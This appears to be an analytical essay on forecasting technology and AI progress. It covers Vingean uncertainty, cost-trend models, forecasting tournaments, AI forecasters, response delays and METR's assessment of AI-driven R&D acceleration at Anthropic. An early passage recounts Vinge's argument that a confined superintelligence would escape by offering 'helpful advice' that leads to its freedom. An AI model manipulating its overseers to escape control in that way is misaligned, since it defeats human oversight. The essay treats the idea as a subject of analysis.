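The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky explains how someone can predict that a stronger mind will succeed without predicting what it will do. In *Belief in Intelligence*, he imagines the chess champion Garry Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky can only guess Kasparov's next move by looking for the best move he himself can see. He would make the same guess if the grandmaster were in that position, but he still expects Kasparov to win.

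Arbital calls this state of mind Vingean uncertainty and illustrates it with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Kasparov. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making the moves they predicted. Its programmers therefore had to give up predicting its moves to build a program that played better than they did, though they still knew it would play to win.

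Suppose an amateur playing chess against Deep Blue assigns a probability to each move it might make, perhaps 30% to an obvious capture and 1% to a queen sacrifice. RandomBlue is a hypothetical program that picks its moves at random using her probabilities. Her forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but she should expect to lose to Deep Blue and has a much better chance against RandomBlue. If RandomBlue sacrifices its queen, the move is probably just a blunder, but if Deep Blue does, she has probably missed something and is in more trouble than she thought.

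Vinge predicted that a superintelligence would escape confinement, and he did not need to know how it would do so. He asked readers to imagine a person confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than the prisoner. Over the years, he argued, the prisoner would surely come up with some "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom.

Deep Blue's goal is known because the rules of chess define winning. Outside chess, people can be reassured that a stronger mind will achieve its goals only if they know those goals and would be happy with the result. If its goals conflict with theirs, they should expect to lose without knowing how. *What is Vingean uncertainty?* notes that people also couldn't predict the side effects of its actions and would struggle to stop its plans. Even a known goal can be dangerous if it omits something important, as in Wiener's example of the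 bottle-maker.

People may be able to guess some of a stronger mind's intermediate aims without knowing its final ones. Arbital gives the hypothetical example of a giant alien machine full of superconducting cables. Someone who found it could infer that the cables carry electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity is for. Similarly, people could expect a mind with unknown goals to seek energy and materials, which are useful for almost anything. They might then foresee a conflict over resources without knowing how to win it.

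Technological change as a whole is harder to predict than Deep Blue in one respect, because no single mind is directing it towards a known goal. Knowing confidently that armies will look for better weapons and drug companies for better drugs isn't enough to predict the combined result.

### Jonas on power and foresight

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas was concerned that people's ability to predict the effects of their actions lags behind their power to cause them. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, he argued that earlier moral philosophers could assume that the effects of an action stayed fairly close to the person who acted. The effects of modern technology spread across the planet and accumulate for generations.

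This gap can grow even while forecasting improves, if power grows faster. The chemists who introduced CFCs understood far more chemistry than their grandparents had, but they also had far more power to change the atmosphere.

Jonas concluded that people have a duty to be cautious when they can't foresee the results of their actions. He thought they should give more weight to predictions of disaster than to predictions of great benefits when the stakes are high enough and experts disagree about which a technology will bring. His reasons were that nobody has the right to gamble with humanity's existence, though people may gamble with their own lives, and that humanity can manage without a great improvement but can't recover from its own destruction.

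Caution also has unforeseen effects. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Germany sped up the closure of its nuclear power stations. As a result, it burned more coal than it otherwise would have, and coal smoke kills people. Sometimes people predict disaster both from developing a technology and from delaying it. Good began his 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Jonas's rule doesn't help people choose between the danger Good saw in delay and the danger that the machine might destroy humanity.

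A defender of Jonas could reply that a delay is usually reversible, while extinction is not. This is a good reason to favour delay in many cases, but some delays do permanent harm, for example if a pandemic arrives before a delayed vaccine. The most defensible version of Jonas's rule is therefore to prefer whichever course leaves people better able to change their minds, which will sometimes mean building something sooner.

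### When feedback can replace foresight

Popper's response to an unpredictable future was to recommend "piecemeal social engineering", in which people pursue one specific goal at a time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the purpose is to let people see whether an action has bad side effects and adjust it. If a government changes twenty things at once and something goes wrong, it may never find out which change was responsible.

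With feedback, people still have to predict the range of things that might happen, but this is often much easier than predicting the particular thing that will. A thermostat works without a weather forecast, for example, but whoever chose the heater had to know roughly how cold the winters get.

Feedback also takes time. Suppose that a harm doubles every *d* days, that people notice it when it reaches size *h*, and that they can no longer contain it once it reaches size *H*. They then have

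*d* × log₂(*H*/*h*) days

to respond. For example, if a new disease doubles every five days, and people notice it at 100 cases and can't contain it beyond a million, they have about 66 days. If it doubles every day, they have about 13. They don't need to have predicted that particular disease, but they do need laboratories and hospitals that were ready before it appeared.

Some harms continue long after people respond to them. CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, so if governments had waited until the damage was intolerable, people would have had to endure it for decades more. Governments needed forecasts to know they had to act earlier.

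Feedback alone cannot deal with irreversible harm because, as Bostrom argued against relying on trial and error, the first error may leave no chance to learn from it. Avoiding such an error takes some foresight, but it can be the conditional kind that Popper thought possible. The physicists who calculated in 1942 whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere could work out what would happen if they set off a bomb without predicting the future of physics. But they could do this only because Teller had thought of the danger, and nobody can make such a calculation for a danger that no one has imagined.

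When people can't foresee an error, they can still try to keep it small. Drug companies test a new vaccine on a few dozen volunteers before giving it to thousands, so an unexpected side effect harms few people and researchers learn from it. This works if the danger appears in a small trial and does not spread beyond it. An experiment with a germ that could escape from one laboratory and infect the world might be too dangerous at any scale.

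## How well people and machines forecast technology

Once a technology exists, forecasters can measure it and extend the trend, and researchers can later check how accurate the forecasts were. Researchers have checked cost forecasts for dozens of technologies and, more recently, forecasts about AI and forecasts made by AI.

### Extending a cost trend

The inflation-adjusted price of solar panels fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013. Over much of the same period, nuclear electricity in the United States became two or three times more expensive. The price of coal has shown no long-term trend in 150 years. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) asked how far someone could have relied on such trends at the time. They gathered cost records for 66 technologies and tested a forecasting method on the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen, including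 beer, polystyrene, transistors and DNA sequencing.

The method treats the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. If y is the natural logarithm of the cost, then

y(next year) = y(this year) + μ + a random shock

The drift, μ, is the average yearly change, and it is negative when costs are falling. The shocks have a standard deviation of s, and their effects last. After a bad year, the cost goes on falling from its new, higher level instead of returning to the old trend line. A forecaster estimates the drift from the last m yearly changes and assumes that it will continue for t more years. In the simple version of the model, the forecast error then has

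variance = s²(t + t²/m)

The t in the brackets comes from the shocks, which accumulate each year. The t²/m comes from misestimating the drift, because a small error in the yearly rate becomes a large one over decades. More data shrinks only the second term.

From 33 years of data on solar panels, Farmer and Lafond estimated a drift of −0.10 a year and a yearly standard deviation of 0.15. Suppose a panel costs $1 today. For a forecast five years ahead, the variance is 0.0225 × (5 + 25/33), or about 0.13, so the standard deviation is 0.36. The central forecast is 61 cents, with a 95% chance that the price will be between 30 cents and $1.23. At twenty years, the standard deviation is 0.85, the central forecast is 14 cents, and the 95% range is 2.6 to 72 cents. The forecaster is surer at twenty years that the price will have fallen, but much less sure how far, because the top of the range is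 28 times the bottom, compared with about 4 times at five years.

Farmer and Lafond tested the method by forecasting from each past year, using only the six most recent years of costs. They made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead and compared them with actual costs. The errors grew as the forecasts reached further ahead, much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. One reason is that good years tend to follow good years, so the shocks add up faster than independent ones would. Doubling the variance in the solar example widens the 20-year range to between about 1 cent and $1.43. After correcting for this, Farmer and Lafond could predict the size of their errors fairly well, which helps anyone who has to plan for more than the central forecast.

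The test makes the method look better than it is, because Farmer and Lafond left out the 13 technologies that had not clearly improved over the whole of their records, including nuclear power. A forecaster in 1960 could not have known that nuclear power would be in this group, and for several decades experts' forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three. The results therefore show how reliably an established trend continues, but are weaker evidence that anyone can tell in advance which technologies will have one.

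Technologies that improve faster also tend to improve less steadily. The cost of DNA sequencing typically fell by more than half each year, but the standard deviation of its yearly changes was over five times that of solar panels. Knowing more about an industry doesn't seem to help forecasters much. Many economists relate costs to cumulative production instead of time, on the theory that manufacturers learn by making things. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that using production improved forecasts only slightly. The two methods usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts, so averaging them would not cancel much of the error.

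### The 2022 tournament

Many important questions have no clear cost record, so people have to use their judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores forecasts from a contest that the institute ran in 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics, and others were superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests. They answered 172 questions, 38 of which have since resolved.

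The biggest surprise was that AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students, in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast error, squares the gap between the probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. On this forecast, treated as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters score 0.95 and the experts 0.84, where lower is better. Somebody who knew nothing and said 50% would have scored 0.25.

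A single surprise is weak evidence of poor forecasting, because events with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 times. But the participants also underestimated AI on three standard tests, which covered mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Across all four questions, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%. Faster general progress in AI would raise all four results, so the errors are not independent and amount to something like one large mistake about AI.

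Participants made the opposite mistake with climate technology, expecting faster progress than occurred. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, whereas the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, whereas the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Their better forecasts on AI may therefore owe more to optimism about technology than to forecasting skill.

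Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were almost equally accurate, and both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical individual forecaster did not beat two simple rules: predicting that nothing will change, and predicting that the current trend will continue. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat the trend rule.

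The simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Their success therefore offers limited reassurance, because someone who predicts every year that civilisation will survive will be right every year until it collapses.

### *AI 2027* against events

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which a fictional company's AI systems take over programming and then research during 2027, and reach superintelligence by the end of that year. The scenario included enough numbers for others to check it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a development expected to take 12 months would take about 18 months.

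Some individual results were far from the average. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the group had expected the best score to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue reached an annual rate of about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the scenario. Weighting each prediction equally, rather than each category, raises the mean pace to 75%, but nearly half of the predictions were about computing power.

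*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, put the pace at 70–90% in August 2026. The two grades are not directly comparable, because the three had removed some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores on which progress had been slow. They judged that their account of coding in early 2026 had held up well, but called their account of mid-2026 "more of a miss". In that account, the Chinese government pulls the country's AI projects together and gives them far more computing power, but there was no sign that this had happened. Their largest numerical error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI, although they suspected that they had chosen a poor survey to measure it.

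The group has also changed its mind about dates more than once. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company whose staff had thought *AI 2027* too fast, says that the scenario's writers moved towards its more conservative view during 2025 and moved back in early 2026. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their forecasts forward again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, after METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They calculated that the estimate implied AI was making progress 1.7 times faster. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by then. All of the forecasters now expect an AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress.

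Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion eleven days later. He compared forecasts of the length of tasks AI can handle, measured by the time a person would need, with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, *AI 2027* implied a task length more than 100 times what either company observed in its own work. Naam argues that real work is messier than benchmarks, which favour neat tasks with a clear right answer.

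Both could be partly right. Naam had little data from Anthropic, the company METR studied, and AI could speed up research a good deal while failing at most long, messy tasks. But competent people looked at the same autumn and disagreed about whether *AI 2027* had predicted slightly or far too much progress. A forecast therefore needs to specify in advance how progress will be measured, or people will end up arguing about how much has already happened.

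### Capabilities, dates and social effects

People can forecast what a technology will be able to do, when it will reach some milestone, or how it will affect society. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asks about all three. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), it surveys computer scientists, economists and technologists every month and compares their views with the public's. Superforecasters also take part. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the panellist Todd (2026) compared some of the panel's forecasts, and several others, with what happened.

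| Subject of the forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, who expected more than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
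| When AI will solve a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024) | September 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Effects on GDP and employment by now | Not large (most forecasters) | Not large |

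Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most and that AI experts did somewhat better. Only the leaders of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, and usually not by much. This fits the 2022 tournament, but Todd chose which forecasts to compare and had argued in early 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030. The AI researchers' estimate of 2054 also shows the risk of relying on expertise, since they expected to wait about thirty years for something that took less than two.

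His explanation of his own errors probably applies to other people too. AI had started improving faster in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether this would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores rise. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a score that has risen from 2% to 4% should next rise to 8%, but it is easy to expect 6%.

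Forecasters did better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a survey in which people predicted AI test results for 2025, and most of the median forecasts were close. The errors went in both directions. As the AI Futures Project notes, respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, and the best system got 81%. Respondents underestimated the revenue of leading AI companies by about half.

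Dates are hard to forecast even for a technology with a steady trend. In the solar example, costs fall by 0.10 a year on the logarithmic scale, and a typical error in a five-year forecast is 0.36, equal to 3.6 years of normal progress. At twenty years, the typical error equals 8.5 years of progress. Someone could correctly predict that solar panels will reach a certain price but be wrong about the date by most of a decade. For a government trying to prepare a defence before a danger arrives, the error in timing may matter most.

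Forecasts of social effects are the hardest to assess. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have a large effect on GDP or employment, but this was close to predicting no change, which is usually correct. People who predicted dramatic effects have done worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions by September, and only one, the Olympiad gold medal, came true. Three of the other four were about work, predicting that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code by 2025, and join the workforce as independent agents that year. The site picks the most prominent predictions it can find, so this is hardly a fair sample. But the forecasts in *AI 2027* were likewise more accurate about programming than about the Chinese government or public opinion.

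Forecast errors measured in percentages, years and dollars have no common scale, so they can't be ranked precisely. On the evidence so far, people have mostly underestimated what AI can do. They have sometimes expected advances far later than they came, and expected new abilities to change everyone's lives sooner than they did. Nobody yet knows whether people could foresee a large social change in time to respond, because the forecasts of GDP and employment have covered only a period without one.

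### Machine forecasters

AI systems now make forecasts too. A typical system combines a language model with scaffolding, which is software that searches the news, breaks the question into smaller ones, runs several models and merges their answers into a probability. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) estimates that good scaffolding improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models.

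AI forecasting systems are hard to test fairly on past events, because a model may have read about the outcome in training or its search tool may find an article published afterwards. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) based its claim of expert-level performance largely on questions about past events. Even with careful precautions, such results are less convincing than results from forecasts of events that haven't happened yet.

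*ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a test that avoids this problem. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly generates 1,000 questions about the future, scores models' answers as events unfold, and compares them with superforecasters' answers. In 2024 the superforecasters clearly beat the best model. By late 2025 they still led by 0.017 points on the Brier score, roughly a year's progress for the models. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* extended the trend and predicted that models would match superforecasters in November 2026, give or take about a year.

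AI systems seem to have drawn level with superforecasters a few months sooner. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and similar sites, which often require judgement about one-off events.

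The institute had not collected new forecasts from superforecasters since 2024. It compared the groups by adjusting for the difficulty of questions that only one group had answered, a method that becomes less reliable as time passes. It planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the machines are being compared with people whose last forecasts were collected two years ago. The objection is sound, although Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the result.

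Another problem, raised in *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), is that forecasters answering ForecastBench's market questions can see the market's current price, which is already a good forecast. Of the 527 people, groups and systems on ForecastBench by August, none had clearly beaten the price they were given, after allowing for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. On these questions, machines may have matched the best human forecasters at a task where copying the market price works about as well as making one's own forecast.

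Better evidence comes from a tournament in which humans and machines answer the same questions during the same period. Metaculus, a forecasting website, sets a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the humans won. The bots lost heavily in the second quarter of 2025, scoring −20.03. In spring 2026 they scored −1.25 on 99 shared questions (Metaculus, 2026). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer score of −0.26, a difference so small that it could easily be chance.

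The best individual humans still forecast slightly better than the machines. In the summer tournament, professionals took the top four places but only six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) found bots in five of the top ten places in an open Metaculus contest that August. A year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He now works with a company that makes an AI forecaster. Accounts of AI forecasting differ partly because of scaffolding. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) notes that ordinary chatbots without it were still well behind the professionals in May.

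Machines are now about as good as the best people at forecasting events a few weeks or months away. Typical questions in the spring tournament were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by March. Such questions are very different from predicting which weapons will exist in 2045. Metaculus instructs the bots it runs to give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This is good advice for most questions, but it would have made their forecasts less accurate on the Olympiad medal, and it could do the same for any abrupt change in technology.

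### Forecasts that people cannot check

If machines make the best forecasts, people may be able to predict further ahead with less understanding of the predictions. They would still have a useful predictive capacity if they could tell when to trust the forecasts.

People can judge a machine's forecasts without understanding how it makes them, provided it has a long record on similar questions. For example, anyone can check a weather forecast by counting how often it rains on days with a 70% chance of rain, even though few people could check the physics behind it. A record also lets people correct a bias they can't explain. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, adjusts its experts' forecasts for pessimism, and it could do the same for a machine whose forecasts were always too pessimistic.

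No one has a track record of forecasting the largest dangers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes asking LEAP's members how AI will have affected society by 2040, and nobody can score their answers until then. A good short-term record isn't an adequate substitute. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions barely correlated with how dangerous they thought the coming century would be, so choosing the most accurate people would not have settled who was right about extinction. There is no obvious reason to expect that choosing the most accurate machine would settle it either.

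When a forecaster has no track record, people have to judge its reasons. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publishes the written arguments of several AI systems next to its experts' forecasts. These arguments are useful even if they don't describe how a system reached its forecast, because readers can check the facts and notice what is left out. But many systems take the median of several runs or models, so there may be no single argument behind the final probability. Language models can also argue persuasively for a wrong answer, so officials who accept a forecast because its explanation sounds good have not checked it.

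Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues that combining human and machine forecasts is better than relying on either alone. Averaging can reduce error when people and machines make different mistakes. Suppose a person and a machine are unbiased and equally accurate, and their errors have a correlation of r. Averaging their forecasts multiplies the expected squared error by (1 + r)/2. This halves the squared error if r is 0, but reduces it by only a tenth if r is 0.8. The real correlation could be high, because machines learn largely from human writing and use the same news as people. Adding more forecasters also doesn't always help. In the summer Metaculus tournament, a team of all 274 bots did much worse than a team of the best ten.

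Popper's conditional predictions, such as what would happen if a government banned a type of research, are harder to check because researchers can score one only if somebody takes the action. If a machine predicts that a line of research will lead to disaster and a government bans that research in time, nobody will find out whether the prediction was right.

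## When technology changes faster than people can respond

Even a correct forecast is little help to people who can't act on it in time. They have to notice a problem, agree on a remedy and carry it out, and the technology usually keeps changing while they do. A rule written for one generation of machines may take effect only after people have started using the next.

Suppose that the capability of a technology doubles every T months, and that a correction takes d months from the first sign of trouble until it works. Before the correction lands, capability grows by a factor of

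2^(d/T)

During a correction that takes six months, capability grows by a factor of about 1.4 if it doubles every 12 months, 2 if it doubles every six months, and 8 if it doubles every two months. In the last case, people respond just as quickly as in the others but end up dealing with something eight times as capable as what they set out to correct. The growth depends only on the ratio of the response time d to the doubling time T, so responding twice as fast helps exactly as much as slowing the technology to half its speed.

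The length of the software tasks AI can complete, measured by the time a person would need, has doubled fairly regularly. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), it now doubles about every four months, compared with every seven months previously. During a six-month delay, it therefore grows by a factor of about 2.8, compared with 1.8 at the earlier rate.

The formula is only an illustration and leaves out a lot. Capability is not a single quantity, and doubling it does not necessarily double the danger. Some remedies work however capable the technology becomes, while others fail suddenly, as a lock does when someone learns to pick it. People can also shorten d by preparing before the first sign of trouble, and T can change during the delay.

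The technology may also help people respond. At Anthropic, AI reviews every proposed code change, and the company estimates that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website. If AI halves both d and T, the factor stays the same. But AI can't shorten every delay. Anthropic points out that greater intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use, or move an election ahead of the date a constitution sets.

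In cybersecurity, finding flaws used to be the slow part of defence, but AI has sped it up so much that patching is now the slow part. Within weeks, Anthropic's model Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in some of the world's most important software. Until somebody installs a patch for a flaw, an attacker with a similar model could find and use it.

### How AI research could feed on itself

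For AI, T could shrink because AI now does part of the research that improves AI. Good described this loop in 1965. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) divides this loop into two parts: AI systems add to the research workforce, and the larger workforce builds better AI systems.

Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose that a company's stock of chips stays fixed and only its software improves. Suppose also that AI does all the research, and that doubling the software's capability doubles the amount of research it does each month. Let r be the number of times capability doubles each time the total amount of research done so far doubles.

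If r is 1, doubling capability requires doubling the total research. Each doubling takes twice as much work as the one before, but the AI is working twice as fast, so each doubling takes the same amount of time. If r is 2, each doubling takes only about 1.4 times as much work as the one before, so progress speeds up. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much work, so progress slows down.

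| r | Work for each doubling, compared with the one before | Speed of research, compared with before | Months taken by the first four doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | 6, 12, 24, 48 |
| 1 | 2 times | 2 times | 6, 6, 6, 6 |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 2 times | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 |

In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. When r is 2, the times shrink so fast that they add up to only about 20 months, however many doublings there are. Capability would become infinite in under two years, like the population in the 1960 model. That can't happen, because there must be some limit to what software can get out of a fixed set of chips, but we can't tell from the calculation how far away that limit is.

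Nobody knows r well. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, of the research group Forethought, used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 in a 2025 model, with a central value of 1.2. At 1.2, each doubling takes about 89% as long as the one before. At 0.4 it takes almost three times as long, and at 3.6 about 60% as long. The range therefore includes both a loop that quickly fades and one that keeps accelerating. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models the same question, but better modelling can't make up for the lack of clean data. AI companies have been adding staff, chips and AI assistance at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each has contributed to progress.

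### Experiments, compute and human judgement

The calculation above assumes that research needs only labour. In practice, researchers also need compute, the processing power of a company's chips, to test their ideas. Suppose labour and compute matter equally, so that research output is proportional to the square root of their product. Doubling the AI workforce without adding chips then raises output by a factor of only about 1.4. Under this assumption, progress speeds up only if r is above 2, rather than above 1.

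Human judgement could be another bottleneck. In an Anthropic study of AI safety research, Claude agents investigated how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and decided how to score the answers, and the agents' method didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

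Anthropic also tested whether its models could choose a good next step in research. It picked 129 moments at which a researcher had gone off course, showed a model the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the suggestion was better than what the researcher did. It rated the suggestion better 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026. Where the researcher had made a strong choice, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. The models' judgement seems to be improving, but these results are far from showing that they can run a research programme.

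Anthropic argues that they may not need to, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Even so, speeding up one part of a process often leaves people waiting for another, and Anthropic says that human review of code has already become a bottleneck. Computer scientists call the general rule Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up a fraction p of the work by a factor of s, the whole process becomes

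1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. With p at 90%, even an infinitely fast AI could make the whole only ten times faster.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence that AI is already speeding up its own development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, published it on 5 November after eleven weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the team's size as about two and a half full-time people. The team interviewed around fifteen employees and examined benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free for the work.

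The data covered models that Anthropic had not released. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR didn't ask to try those models itself, and that Anthropic could refuse particular requests. METR could place an unreleased model on the timeline using the date most Anthropic employees got access to it. This matters because a model can help build its successor long before the public hears of it.

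METR's main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval understates the uncertainty in the estimate because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks are, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When it included other companies' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that this drop may have occurred because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

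Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could suggest a single jump when Mythos appeared, with the same rate of progress before and after. The newer, unreleased models make this much less plausible and strengthen the case for a lasting change in the rate.

Most of the METR team concluded, partly from evidence other than AECI, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised to learn that it was 1.3 times as fast, or 3 times. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, where it is easy to tell whether an answer is right, and progress on messier work may be slower.

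Speedups of 1.3 and 3 give very different results in the delay formula. Suppose that AI capability used to double every six months and that its doubling time has shrunk in proportion to METR's estimate of the speedup. During a six-month delay, capability would now grow by a factor of 2.5 if progress is 1.3 times as fast, 3.7 if it is 1.9 times as fast, and 8 if it is three times as fast.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has risen by 90%, AI alone would have raised it by about 72%, to roughly 1.7 times the earlier pace, which matches the AI Futures Project's figure. The 80% estimate is the weakest of METR's main findings. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. One researcher thought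 hiring was probably the biggest factor, and METR thought that causes other than AI had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025.

It was more confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) adds that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. But Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life" suggesting that it soon might. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

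Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove any information that was not already public. It removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR was free to disclose the removals and to state its broadest conclusions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other companies how to go faster. That is a serious reason, since publishing the details might shorten T everywhere. But the redactions leave the public relying on the judgement of a small team whose members did not fully agree, and who know they could lose future access if they are critical.

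Bot Mutiny mentions two other reasons for caution. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities before METR reached a conclusion about it. One member of METR's team also received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and turned it down. METR disclosed the offer and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

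The assessment also shows how long outside checks can take. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa reports that the company's private estimate was a factor of just under 2, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it found a figure above 2 plausible. In a companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. The public learned this about 16 weeks after 15 July, long enough for the length of task AI can complete to nearly double at the current rate. People would still have had to act on the finding.

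### What the companies measured themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published figures on how much AI helps their researchers. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), also published in September, reported OpenAI's estimate that AI agents did three days' work for each day its human researchers worked.

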